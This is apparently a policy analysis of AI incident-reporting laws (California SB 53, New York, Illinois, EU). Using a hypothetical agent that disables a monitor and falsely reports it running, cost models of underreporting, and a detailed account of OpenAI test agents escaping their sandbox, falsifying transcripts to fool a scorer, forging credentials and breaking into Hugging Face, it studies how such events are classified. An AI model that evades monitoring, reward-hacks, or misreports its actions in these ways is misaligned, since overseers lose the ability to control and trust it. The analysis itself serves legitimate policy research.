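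Weight theft qualifies only if it "results in" death or injury, and that harm can come long after the theft. Thieves might copy a model's weights in March, and someone might use a modified copy in October to sabotage a chemical plant, injuring two workers. The developer could call the sabotage a separate crime by strangers, or it might never learn of the connection. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can often see an event such as a theft but not the harm that follows, because the harm happens outside its systems.

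### Whether calling a failure a defect avoids reporting

Calling a failure a bug does very little to help a company avoid reporting it in the EU. Malfunctions count, and the Commission's draft even includes performance below the level promised in the provider's technical documentation. A provider that uses that label has conceded this part of the definition, so it can avoid reporting only by disputing the harm or the cause.

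Three of California's four categories apply regardless of why the model behaved as it did. If a model escapes control because of a typing error in a settings file, that still counts as loss of control. The California Legislature also wrote in the Act's findings that catastrophic risks can come from "malfunctions" as well as malicious uses, citing loss of control as an example.

The catastrophic-harm category has one small opening. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable" risk, so a company could blame a disaster on a bug that nobody could have foreseen. The argument would be weak, since the Act names unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control as routes to catastrophe. The state would also learn of a billion-dollar disaster even if the company didn't report it.

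The word "defect" matters mainly in the deception category, because people don't normally accuse a faulty component of deceiving anyone. The claim about bugs is wrong for most of the statutory text, but it is partly right for harmless failures, which only the deception category covers.

### Deception, hallucination or reward hacking

AI researchers have several milder terms than "deception" for a model's false statement. "Hallucination" means the model produced a plausible falsehood, such as an invented book title. "Reward hacking" means the model found a way to score well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. In the silent monitor example, the agent wrote that every safeguard had stayed on. It may have been filling in what such summaries usually contain, or training may have rewarded summaries that report success. Either explanation could be true even if the statement also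 deceived the engineer who read it.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a METR case in which a model that had to update a web app instead made a fake version and took a screenshot of it. Most people would call this deceptive, and most AI researchers would also call it reward hacking. But SB 53's deception category requires that the deception be "against the frontier developer" and that the model use it to subvert that developer's controls or monitoring. A customer who receives a fake screenshot is not the developer. If the silent monitor had belonged to a bank that rented the model, the category would probably not apply, however the bank or the developer described the incident.

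SB 53 does not specify whether "deceptive" refers to what the model was trying to do or only to the effect on the people overseeing it. The answer determines whether "hallucination" is a good reason not to report a failure. Arnold and Llerena call deception notoriously hard to define, especially if the definition depends on an AI agent's intentions.

The statute's wording favours a reading that requires intent. The model must use deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls or monitoring, and in ordinary English that phrase describes a purpose. People also distinguish lying from being mistaken. If the law ignored that distinction, every garbled status message that confused a monitor would count as deception. Developers would then have to check huge numbers of these messages, even though the requirement of increased catastrophic risk would exclude nearly all of them.

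One argument for the effect reading is that "techniques" refers to methods, which can mislead people regardless of intent. Similarly, under California's consumer law, an advertisement can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers, even if the company meant no harm. According to the Act's findings, reporting should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", and a model that regularly misinforms its overseers is a risk even if it does so unintentionally.

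An intent requirement is also hard to apply because nobody has a reliable way to establish what a model was trying to do, certainly not within 15 days, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria for escalating incidents because responders can rarely determine it when they first assess an event. They point to the World Health Organization's rules, which apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

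A court could also infer purpose from conduct, as courts do with people. The inference is fairly strong if an agent edits one setting and then writes one false sentence about that setting, and much weaker if the agent's summary contains a dozen unrelated mistakes. This is probably the most workable reading of the Act, and it would require a company to support a claim of "hallucination" with logs. But it applies only once a court or regulator examines the case. Until then, a company can read the Act as requiring intent, find no proof of it and close the ticket.

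### Tests designed to provoke the behaviour

The deception category excludes what a model does in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exception, a team trying to provoke deception would have to consider filing a report each time it succeeded, and its employer might discourage such tests.

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can find security holes in a practice network, and the model deletes entries from the log that the testers use to monitor it. The company describes this as "observed during a security evaluation", which is true, but the test was designed to elicit hacking, and deleting the entries is deception. Arnold and Llerena also read the exception as covering only the behaviour a test was designed to elicit when they discuss OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test of hacking ability. The state said that the break-in did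 not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

A company can widen the exception by describing its test more broadly. If it says it was studying "how the model behaves under adversarial conditions", then deleting a log is arguably behavior the test was designed to elicit. A test plan written before the run would be good evidence of what the test was designed to elicit, but a description written after someone had read the logs would not.

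Testing and use also overlap. Developers often try a new model on real internal work before they release it, and a company could call that period a "pilot evaluation". The silent monitor example involves ordinary overnight work, so the exception should not apply unless the company later describes that night as a trial. Companies could relabel use as testing in all three states. The EU's definition has no equivalent exception because it depends on harm.

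### What one event shows about catastrophe

The deception must also occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this would be the hardest part of the definition to meet in the Hugging Face case, because an event with limited financial harm and no injuries is far less severe than a disaster that kills dozens of people.

The Act gives no baseline for measuring the increase in risk. A model's deception of its developer can only show that the risk was already higher than people had believed, since the deception does not itself make the model more dangerous. This reading fits the word "demonstrates". Oddly, though, it means that a developer that had already rated its model as likely to evade oversight could say it learned nothing new from the event, while a developer with a more optimistic assessment would have to report the same event.

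Whether an event must be reported also depends on how generally the company describes it. Suppose an agent that processes expense claims changes an approval rule and hides the change from its developer's monitor, and the developer also sells the same model for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The company could truthfully write "An agent with access to expense claims concealed a rule change," which has no obvious connection to mass death. It could also truthfully write "A model that we sell for screening orders of synthetic DNA conceals changes from its overseers," which does have an obvious connection. The narrower description could keep the event out of the reporting system in all three states.

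Arnold and Llerena object that this requirement is circular. A developer or regulator often cannot tell whether an event shows greater risk without more information, which reporting is meant to produce.

### Three true accounts of the silent monitor

A lawyer would need a few more facts to apply the whole category to the silent monitor example. The company is a frontier developer and built the model itself. The monitor blocked the agent eleven times before the agent edited the configuration file. Just before the edit, the agent wrote in its working notes that the monitor was preventing the repair. The agent had access to one data pipeline that night, but the company also uses the same model, with much wider permissions, to maintain the servers that store its model weights. Earlier tests had not found the model switching off safeguards.

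An employee could describe the night in any of these ways without writing anything false.

| Description | Deceptive technique? | Increased catastrophic risk? | Likely result in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A permissions error let an overnight repair job switch off command monitoring for six hours. The job's summary wrongly listed monitoring as active." | Not on its face | The lawyer does not reach the question | No report |
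| "After eleven blocked attempts, the agent switched off the monitor. It then reported that the monitor was on. It had access to one data pipeline." | Probably | Doubtful | Borderline, probably no report |
| "A model that also maintains our weight servers switched off a monitor that was blocking it, then reported that the monitor was on. Earlier tests had not found this." | Probably | Arguably | Report within 15 days |

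The first description calls the agent a "repair job". A job can have permissions and errors, but most readers would not think that it could deceive anyone. The lawyer sees a wrong entry in a summary, finds no deceptive technique and does not investigate further.

The second restores the order of events, which makes deception much harder to rule out. Under the effect reading, falsely stating that a monitor is running is a deceptive technique. Under the intent reading, the eleven blocks are evidence of a motive, and so is the working note if the description's author attaches it. The company can still reasonably argue that the agent's deception subverted nothing, because the agent disabled the monitor openly in a configuration file and the monitor was already off by the time of the false summary. The best answer is that engineers also rely on the agent's summaries to oversee it, so a false summary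 subverts that oversight. Even if the company accepts this, it can say that an agent confined to one data pipeline does not demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe.

The third description mentions the model's other job. A model that switches off oversight and misreports it could do much more damage on the servers that store the weights, and the Act's definition lists evading the developer's control as one route to catastrophe. The earlier tests provide a baseline for measuring the "increase". A lawyer could still dispute the increase, but a careful one would probably file a report.

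A neutral assessor with all these facts would probably reach the third result. A company that relied on the first ticket and filed nothing would therefore have reclassified the event, even though the ticket was accurate. The second description is harder to judge. If the company used the model only for data pipelines, that description would leave out very little, and not reporting would be defensible.

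### When the company discovered it, and how many times it happened

California gives a company 15 days to report after "discovering the critical safety incident", so the company can gain time by treating a failure as unexplained. Suppose an engineer posts on 3 March that the agent may have misreported the monitor's status. The safety team confirms this on 20 March, and the lawyers decide on 14 April that the event meets the definition. The report is due on 18 March, 4 April or 29 April, depending on which step counts as discovery. In the meantime, the company can call the event a "suspected anomaly". A court might well decide that a company has discovered an incident once it knows the facts, regardless of its lawyers' view, but the Act does not specify this.

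The delay would be harder to defend in New York and Illinois, where the reasonable-belief test would probably start the 72 hours on 20 March and make the report due on 23 March. In the EU, the Commission's draft would require organisations that use a high-risk system to tell its provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident, which would make it harder for the provider to stay unaware of one.

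A company must also decide whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, a question Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems. If an agent misreports a monitor's status in 40 sessions, the company can open 40 tickets, each describing a small inaccuracy. A single ticket covering all 40 sessions would describe a persistent tendency to mislead overseers, which is much better evidence of increased risk.

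Splitting also helps a company stay below the thresholds for catastrophe, because the 50 casualties or $1 billion must arise from "a single incident". If copies of one model carry out 30 cyberattacks in a week and each causes $50 million in damage, the total is $1.5 billion, but none of the attacks comes close to the threshold if the company counts them separately.

California's fines create the opposite incentive because they apply per violation. Forty unreported incidents could in principle cost a large developer $40 million, while one could cost it $1 million. A company might therefore treat a failure as many small incidents when deciding whether to report it, but argue that it was one large incident if the Attorney General sues.

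The EU has a partial rule for combining events. The same unlawful practice by one operator in at least three member states at the same time can count as a "widespread infringement". But under the Commission's draft, the provider has to report the practice only if it also qualifies as a serious incident, so a provider could still describe it as a series of minor incidents.

### Ten incidents and the triggers that need harm

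Gomez and colleagues tested whether criteria for escalating incidents identify the ones they should. They wrote an eight-step flow chart for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, then applied it on paper to ten incidents. At each step they asked whether the incident would trigger escalation, and on what evidence available at the time. They also changed details, such as the number of countries affected or the data available from the developer, to see when the result would change.

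The ten incidents came out as follows:

- **Escalate (five incidents).** State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure. Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The other three were psychological harm among chatbot users, Russian-funded influence campaigns that used AI-written news, and a campaign to plant disinformation in AI training data.
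- **Alert (two incidents).** Researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained 1.5 million access tokens. A coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.
- **Discard (three incidents).** These were an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI involvement, military targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

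The flow chart worked best when one severe event had an identifiable AI cause, and less well for small harms that add up. In the Grok case, a single image scored as a moderate harm, and the incident escalated only after the images were grouped together. The scoring is hard to follow, because the paper also reports that neither the Grok case nor the psychological harm reached the required severity in any single category of harm.

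The exercise tested the authors' own flow chart, and they drew their conclusions about the laws by comparing the statutory texts with what they learned from the exercise. They find that most of the legal triggers do not apply until harm occurs. This is true of all four parts of the EU's definition, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights, and of every Californian category except deception. The paper quotes SB 53's whistleblower definition, which is wider than the one for reporting, so the gap in the reporting duty for weight theft is larger than the paper suggests.

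Most of these failures fall outside the legal definitions. The coding agent's attack on the maintainer, for example, injured nobody and was not aimed at the developer's monitoring, so it would not be reportable under SB 53 however it was described. That leaves California relying entirely on the deception category for early warning, and that category is the most vaguely worded of the four.

The paper also finds that laws assessing incidents one at a time miss harms that accumulate, and that the company decides where one incident ends and the next begins. It finds some thresholds untestable in practice. For example, developers have no agreed measure of "serious harm to a person's health", so each has to supply its own.

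Ten incidents are a small sample, and the paper acknowledges that other assessors might have made different judgement calls. Its structured variations changed the facts of an incident but not the wording. A more direct test of reclassification would give separate groups of assessors differently worded accounts of the same facts and count how often each group decided to report.

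## What a developer gains and risks by choosing the milder label

A developer gains from a milder label when reporting would harm it more than keeping quiet and risking exposure. In the silent monitor example, reporting means paying lawyers, answering the state's questions and perhaps delaying a product. Keeping quiet has no consequences for the developer unless outsiders learn what the agent did and the authority decides that the developer should have reported it.

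### A simple model of the choice

Call the cost of reporting *r*. The expected cost of not reporting is then *q* × *a* × (*F* + *L*), where:

- *q* is the chance that the event comes to light anyway;
- *a* is the chance that the authority then rejects the milder label;
- *F* is the fine;
- *L* is the company's other losses, such as lawsuits and cancelled contracts.

The milder label pays when *r* is larger than that product.

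Suppose that reporting costs $5 million, an unreported event has a 30% chance of being discovered, the fine is $1 million and the other losses are $20 million. These figures are illustrative. If the definition is vague and the authority is as likely to accept the label as to reject it, not reporting costs an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × $21 million, or $3.15 million, which is $1.85 million less than reporting. If the definition is clearer and the authority would reject the label nine times in ten, the average cost of not reporting rises to $5.67 million, so reporting is cheaper. With these figures, reporting becomes cheaper once the chance of rejection exceeds about 79%.

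The two cases differ only in the wording of the law. A borderline event could also have an even chance of rejection, but vague wording makes more events look borderline, including some that a neutral assessor would call reportable. In a coverage gap, *a* is zero. That may be the usual situation so far, since nearly every 2026 incident that *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) examines appears to fall outside SB 53's definition.

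The table starts from the vague definition and changes the figures shown.

| Figures changed | Expected cost of not reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.15m | Milder label |
| Clearer definition (*a* = 0.9) | $5.67m | Report |
| Fine of $10m | $4.5m | Milder label |
| Fine of $30m | $7.5m | Report |
| Other losses of $40m | $6.15m | Report |
| 55% chance of exposure | $5.78m | Report |
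| Clearer definition, but 18% chance of exposure | $3.4m | Milder label |

California's $1 million cap hardly affects the result. With the vague definition, the fine accounts for only $150,000 of the $3.15 million expected loss. A frontier developer too small to face fines under SB 53 would still expect to lose $3 million from the other losses. To make reporting cheaper through the fine alone, California would have to raise it to more than $13 million. The $10 million fine that New York's legislature first passed for a first violation would have been too small, but its $30 million fine for later violations would have been enough. The EU's maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in turnover is €300 million. With the same figures in euros, even a 10% chance of rejection would make reporting cheaper if the company expected the Commission to impose the maximum.

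The closest published model concerns computer security. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models two firms whose systems can infect each other. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it detects. The authority audits some firms at random, and if it finds an unreported breach, the firm pays a sanction on top of the cost of disclosure. A firm therefore reports only if the chance of an audit is at least the disclosure cost divided by the sum of the disclosure cost and the sanction. That minimum is about 17% if disclosure costs a fifth as much as the sanction, and about 83% if it costs five times as much. Without audits, no firm in the model reports unless disclosure is free.

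Laube and Böhme assume that an audit finds every breach and that everyone agrees on what a breach is. Neither assumption fits the silent monitor, where an auditor could read the whole log and still disagree with the company about what counts as "deceptive techniques". The 83% is therefore probably too low if the fine is the only threat. Their model also shows that society is better off without audits to enforce reporting if disclosure is expensive and the authority is bad at passing on what it learns.

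### Making a report cheaper than silence

A government can encourage reporting by making silence riskier or by reducing the penalty for those who report. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) is the standard analysis of the second approach. Suppose a factory spills a chemical and has a 10% chance of getting caught and paying $1 million. If the fine for confessing is slightly less than $100,000, the factory will confess. It expects to pay almost the same either way, so it is about as careful as before. The government saves the cost of finding the spill, and the factory swaps an uncertain penalty for a certain one, which benefits it if it dislikes risk.

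The scheme depends on the government controlling how much reporting costs a developer. SB 53 fines developers for failing to report an incident, not for having one, so California has no fine for the incident itself that it could reduce in exchange for a report. Most of the cost of reporting comes from the developer's own legal fees, customers' reactions and possible lawsuits. In the worked example, that cost would have to fall from $5 million to below $3.15 million for reporting to be the cheaper choice under the vague definition.

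Keeping reports confidential somewhat lowers the incentive to choose the milder label. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that reporting systems may work better with safe harbours (protection from some legal consequences for those who report) or other incentives. It also says they are likely to work better for risks that companies have a shared interest in reporting. A developer might readily report a new way of stealing model weights, because its competitors' reports would help it too, but it has less reason to volunteer that its own agent lied to it.

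The factory also knows that it spilled the chemical, but a developer may not be sure whether it has had a critical safety incident. If it isn't sure, it can't be certain that it would be penalized for not reporting, so even a large discount on the penalty may not persuade it to report.

### Vague standards and sharp thresholds

Legislators could reduce that doubt by writing a more exact definition. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content the government settles in advance, from standards, whose content a court or regulator settles after the event. "More than 50 people" is close to a rule, while "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a standard. Rules usually take more effort to write than standards but less to interpret and apply. People are more likely to follow a rule if they can easily work out how it applies to them.

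Rules make most sense for situations that recur often, because the government pays to draft a rule once and everybody benefits each time it applies. Failures of frontier models are fairly rare and very different from one another, which is an argument for a standard. But Kaplow's analysis is mainly about the cost of working out what the law requires. A developer that would rather not report also benefits from doubt about what the law requires, because that doubt makes the authority less likely to reject its label.

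American data breach laws give some idea of how much this kind of discretion matters. In 39 states, a company that loses customers' data need not notify them if it judges that the breach is not reasonably likely to harm them. In *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017) compared about 1,500 publicly reported breaches from 2014 and 2015. After adjusting for each state's mix of industries, they found 21% fewer reported breaches in states with this exemption (95% confidence interval 3% to 35%).

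The comparison suggests that companies use the discretion a law gives them, but the 21% does not measure reclassification, because some of the missing notices would have concerned harmless breaches, which the exemption is meant to cover. The comparison is also imprecise because the database lists each breach by the location of the company's headquarters, while the duty to notify depends on where customers live.

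A sharp threshold has a different weakness. When damage is just above it, a company can avoid reporting by making a small change to the figures, so cases will collect just below it. Suppose damage to a €100,000 machine is reportable only if it exceeds 5% of the purchase price. If the repair bill is €5,200, the company can avoid reporting by leaving out €300 of labour. With a bill of €90,000, it would have to leave out at least €85,000.

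Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found this pattern in Chinese accident statistics. From 2004, the central government set each province yearly "death ceilings" for several types of accident, and exceeding them hurt officials' chances of promotion. Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012. Many year-end totals were at or just below the ceilings and far fewer were just above, but nine-month totals showed no such break.

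Classification was one way officials could lower their death counts. According to a newspaper investigation that Fisman and Wang cite, a road victim who died within seven days counted as a road death, while one who died on the eighth day counted as a natural death. In an American Economic Association interview, *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), Fisman says the study does not claim that deaths went unreported, only that officials found some margin on which to "fudge the numbers". The bunching was weaker for fires and for accidents that killed several people, perhaps because those are harder to reclassify. Some of the fall in deaths may have been real, but the data can't show how much.

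Car inspections show a similar pattern. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a US state tightened its emissions limit, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. The number of test results also dropped abruptly at the limit.

If developers reclassify failures to stay under a numerical threshold, statisticians can look for an unusual cluster of cases just below it, but they need hundreds of cases. California may receive only a handful of reports a year, and three incidents that each injured 49 people would not prove that anyone had reclassified them. The vague deception standard has no numerical threshold, so even a large number of reports would not show this pattern.

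### Milder wording without a decision to hide anything

The model describes a company that weighs costs, but an incident can go unreported without anyone doing that. In the case of the silent monitor, the engineer on call might pick "monitoring outage" from a menu because it is the closest option. Her manager might then lower the severity by one level because the monitor is running again and his team has a release on Thursday. A lawyer might change "the agent disabled monitoring" to "monitoring became inactive" because nobody has yet established why it happened. Each of them could defend the choice, but together they have reclassified the incident as an outage.

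People with a conflict of interest often believe their own judgements. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that people's judgements shifted towards the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public statements, which suggests they meant what they said. If the same holds at an AI company, the threat of a larger fine may do little to stop a manager from choosing the milder label, because he believes it is accurate.

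In *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, the self-serving bias disappeared when the people playing auditors belonged to groups that pressured members to follow group goals. A safety team that takes pride in catching bad behaviour might therefore classify the silent monitor more neutrally than the team with a release deadline. Group pressure could also favour the milder label if the group's main goal is to ship the product.

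Repetition can have a similar effect. Lemieux and Abouzeid apply criminologists' work on organisations to AI incidents, including the idea that organisations come to treat repeated anomalies as normal. Engineers who have closed 40 tickets about monitors that went quiet are unlikely to consider whether the 41st should be reported to the state.

Lawyers influence the wording more deliberately, often because they worry about lawsuits. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022), in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?*, report that businesses that suspect a cyber incident increasingly first call a lawyer, who then coordinates the rest of the response. It was then unclear how much this changed investigations. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), they interviewed lawyers, security specialists and insurance professionals, and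 concluded that the effect was often serious.

Lawyers told researchers that they had tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring vulnerabilities, for example with red labels, according to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. Investigators who did write reports were often told to avoid "gratuitous language", according to the same study, quoted in The Stack. These lawyers were thinking about future plaintiffs, not reporting laws, but a lawyer at an AI company may have only the softened report to read when deciding whether an event is reportable. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, there is no reason to think that AI will be immune from the problem.

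### When it pays not to look

Because California's deadline runs from discovery, a developer may be better off not investigating a puzzling event. Suppose an engineer has found the six-hour gap, and there is a 40% chance that the logs contain the agent's note about the monitor preventing the repair. Reporting would cost the company $5 million, and it would report only if it investigated and found the note. Investigating therefore costs an average of $2 million, plus the cost of the investigation itself.

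If the company closes the ticket without investigating, it can truthfully say that it never discovered an incident. Suppose the authority would have a 20% chance of rejecting that defence if the gap became public. With the same figures as before, the expected cost of not looking is 0.3 × 0.2 × $21 million, or $1.26 million, which is $740,000 less than the cost of investigating. The reasonable-belief tests in New York and Illinois should weaken the defence. If they raised the chance of rejection to 35%, not looking would cost $2.2 million and investigating would be cheaper.

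The calculation leaves out the value of knowing why an agent switched off its monitor, which could easily exceed $740,000 if the same model maintains the company's servers. The incentive to choose the milder label matters most for events that look like one-off glitches, because engineers expect to learn little from them.

A company may also have honest reasons to be slow to report. Bisogni and colleagues studied notification letters from 2014 in four states and found that companies took an average of 44 days after discovering a data breach to tell the people affected. An AI developer still assessing an event after 15 days may be stalling, or it may just be taking about as long as other companies do.

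In Laube and Böhme's model, by contrast, an audited firm is sanctioned for an unreported breach whether or not it knew about it. This removes the reward for ignorance but also punishes firms that looked carefully and missed something, because auditors cannot tell concealment from ignorance. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), which presents another of their models, suggests that firms with a reporting duty may spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them.

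### When reporting is the better choice

Reputation is probably the strongest incentive to report. In the basic model, the company suffers its other losses only if the authority rejects its label, but customers and journalists may react before the authority decides. If the company loses the whole $20 million as soon as the event becomes public, not reporting costs 0.3 × ($20 million + 0.5 × $1 million), or $6.15 million. Reporting is then cheaper even with the vague definition, as long as the report spares the company those losses.

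The actual losses could be far larger. Bisogni and colleagues review earlier studies of how breaches affect share prices. One found a fall of 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, another found a fall of 2.1% within two days of a security breach, and others found mixed effects. For a company worth $100 billion, 0.6% is $600 million. Losses on that scale give a developer reason to avoid a scandal over concealment, but also to fear that a confidential report will leak.

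The data breach laws offer some evidence that reputation matters more than legal penalties. Neither limits on fines nor customers' right to sue over a missing notice made a significant difference to the number of reported breaches. States that required companies to tell credit agencies about larger breaches had 34% more reported breaches. Bisogni and colleagues think companies fear the damage if a hidden breach emerges later, though they also suggest the credit agencies may simply have spread the news.

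Disclosing first also has advantages. A company that announces a breach can explain that such breaches are common in its industry and don't necessarily reflect poor security. That explanation is much less convincing if the company hides the breach and somebody else reveals it, because the company has also misled its customers. A developer that reports to California gets only part of this benefit, since the public will not see the report, but if the event comes out later, the developer can at least say that it told the state.

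Employees affect the chance that an event comes to light. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 2% chance of telling an outsider, independently of the others. If ten people know, the chance that at least one will speak is about 18%, and the milder label is better for the developer even under the clearer definition. If 40 people know, the chance is about 55%, and reporting is better even under the vague definition. Real colleagues influence each other, so the chances are not independent, but a failure is still harder to keep quiet when many people know about it. SB 53's protections for employees who raise serious dangers should make each of them more likely to speak.

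Liability for false statements has a narrower effect. A developer that knows about the silent monitor but publicly says its safeguards have never failed could face a separate penalty for misleading the public. The ban does not cover a vague but accurate ticket in an internal system, because the ticket is not a public statement. The developer can respond to the ban by saying less, which does not help the state learn about the failure.

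The risks also accumulate if a company regularly chooses the milder label. With a 30% chance of exposure and an even chance that the authority then rejects the label, each unreported event has a 15% chance of ending in rejection. Over ten such events, the chance of at least one rejection is about 80%, if the events are independent. The authority might then reopen the others. A company that expects to deal with the same regulator for years has more reason to report than one that considers each event separately.

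These forces are strongest when an event harms outsiders, who can complain, or when many employees know about it. They are weakest for a harmless failure inside the company, the kind that could give the state an early warning. If only three people know about the silent monitor, the same 2% assumption gives a 6% chance of exposure. Even under the clearer definition, not reporting would then cost about $1.1 million on average, compared with $5 million for reporting. California would need a fine of about $74 million to make the two costs equal.

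## The OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face tested against the reporting laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. SB 53 had been in force for six months, but California said the event did not meet the Act's reporting threshold. OpenAI and outside investigators have since published enough detail for others to check that conclusion. The break-in injured nobody, so whether it met the threshold depends almost entirely on whether OpenAI's models deceived OpenAI.

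### From stray notes to a break-in

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, environments that limit what an agent can reach. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around the same time.

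Another warning came on 27 June, when a security tool detected unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the package store knocked it offline, and responders then found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The incident-response leaders did not yet see how significant the agents' messages to one another were.

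Agents reached the internet again on 8 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the research group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code inside Hugging Face's systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

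The two companies then worked out separately what had happened:

- **16 July.** Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. It did not know which model was behind the agent, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts.
- **17 July.** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.
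- **20 July.** After an alert the day before, OpenAI found evidence that the intruder was its own agents. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.
- **21 July.** OpenAI announced its models' role.
- **26 August.** OpenAI published its technical report, and METR published its investigation.

METR's evidence is good but incomplete. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, although METR says it marks every redaction that is important to its conclusions.

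### The categories that require harm

"Loss of control" is the most natural description of what happened. Hundreds of agents attacked another company for two and a half days without OpenAI's knowledge. But SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the event falls outside that category whatever OpenAI calls it. If the agents had broken into a hospital and caused a patient's death, OpenAI would have had to report the same behaviour.

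The break-in also resembles the kind of catastrophe the Act describes, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. However, the harm was far below the Act's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The weight-theft category does not apply either, because OpenAI's account includes no theft of model weights and nobody was hurt.

### The dispute over the fourth category

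Under the remaining category, deception, OpenAI had to report the event only if its models deceived the company to subvert its controls or monitoring, the exception for tests did not apply, and the event demonstrated increased catastrophic risk. The state's position, which Pho reported on 9 September, is correct if any of these conditions fails.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reached the same conclusion in July with a shorter argument. The San Francisco broadcaster said that the Act covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first claim omits the Act's deception category. The second is too broad, because the exclusion applies only to deception in a test designed to elicit it.

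Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, thought the answer was "far from clear". They agreed that the three harm categories did not apply. On deception, they pointed out that the models had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, but said the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task. They thought the event could meet one or more parts of the deception category but were much less sure that it met all of them.

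The July analysis was written when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August reports answer that question, which makes the case for reporting stronger.

### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

METR found that many agents tried to hide their methods. OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they tried to make the cheating look legitimate.

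At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% falsified parts of them. METR saw only small tests of the technique but could not rule out having missed more sophisticated uses.

OpenAI also reports that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter records to trick the evaluator and were very open about this in their written reasoning. It says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This claim is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that agents had changed the recorded output in transcripts OpenAI supplied. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

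An intent requirement would normally help a developer, but it helps OpenAI less here because the agents wrote down their purpose. One of them considered giving the scorer a "sanitized fake trajectory", a false record of its work. If the Act's test is about effects instead, OpenAI has the better argument, because it never ran the check that the agents were trying to fool, so their false records misled nobody.

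Another difficulty is that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and METR and OpenAI both found little or no sign that they were targeting human reviewers. The scorer was part of OpenAI's test, so deceiving it is arguably deceiving OpenAI. But OpenAI could say that a scorer only measures performance, so it is not part of the company's "controls or monitoring". The state could reply that the agents expected a check for cheating, and that checking a model's conduct is monitoring. The state's argument seems stronger, because OpenAI uses these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs.

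The agents also forged administrator credentials, which OpenAI's package store accepted. A forged credential is a false claim about who is requesting access, and here it defeated a control. People don't usually mean this by a model deceiving its developer, but the Act does not define "deceptive techniques".

The reason for the break-in also affects how it could be classified. In July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR concluded that they did it mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If METR is right, the break-in was part of an effort to deceive OpenAI's test, and a lawyer could treat the whole event as deception. If the models broke in only to get the answers, it looks more like theft.

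### Whether the test exception applies

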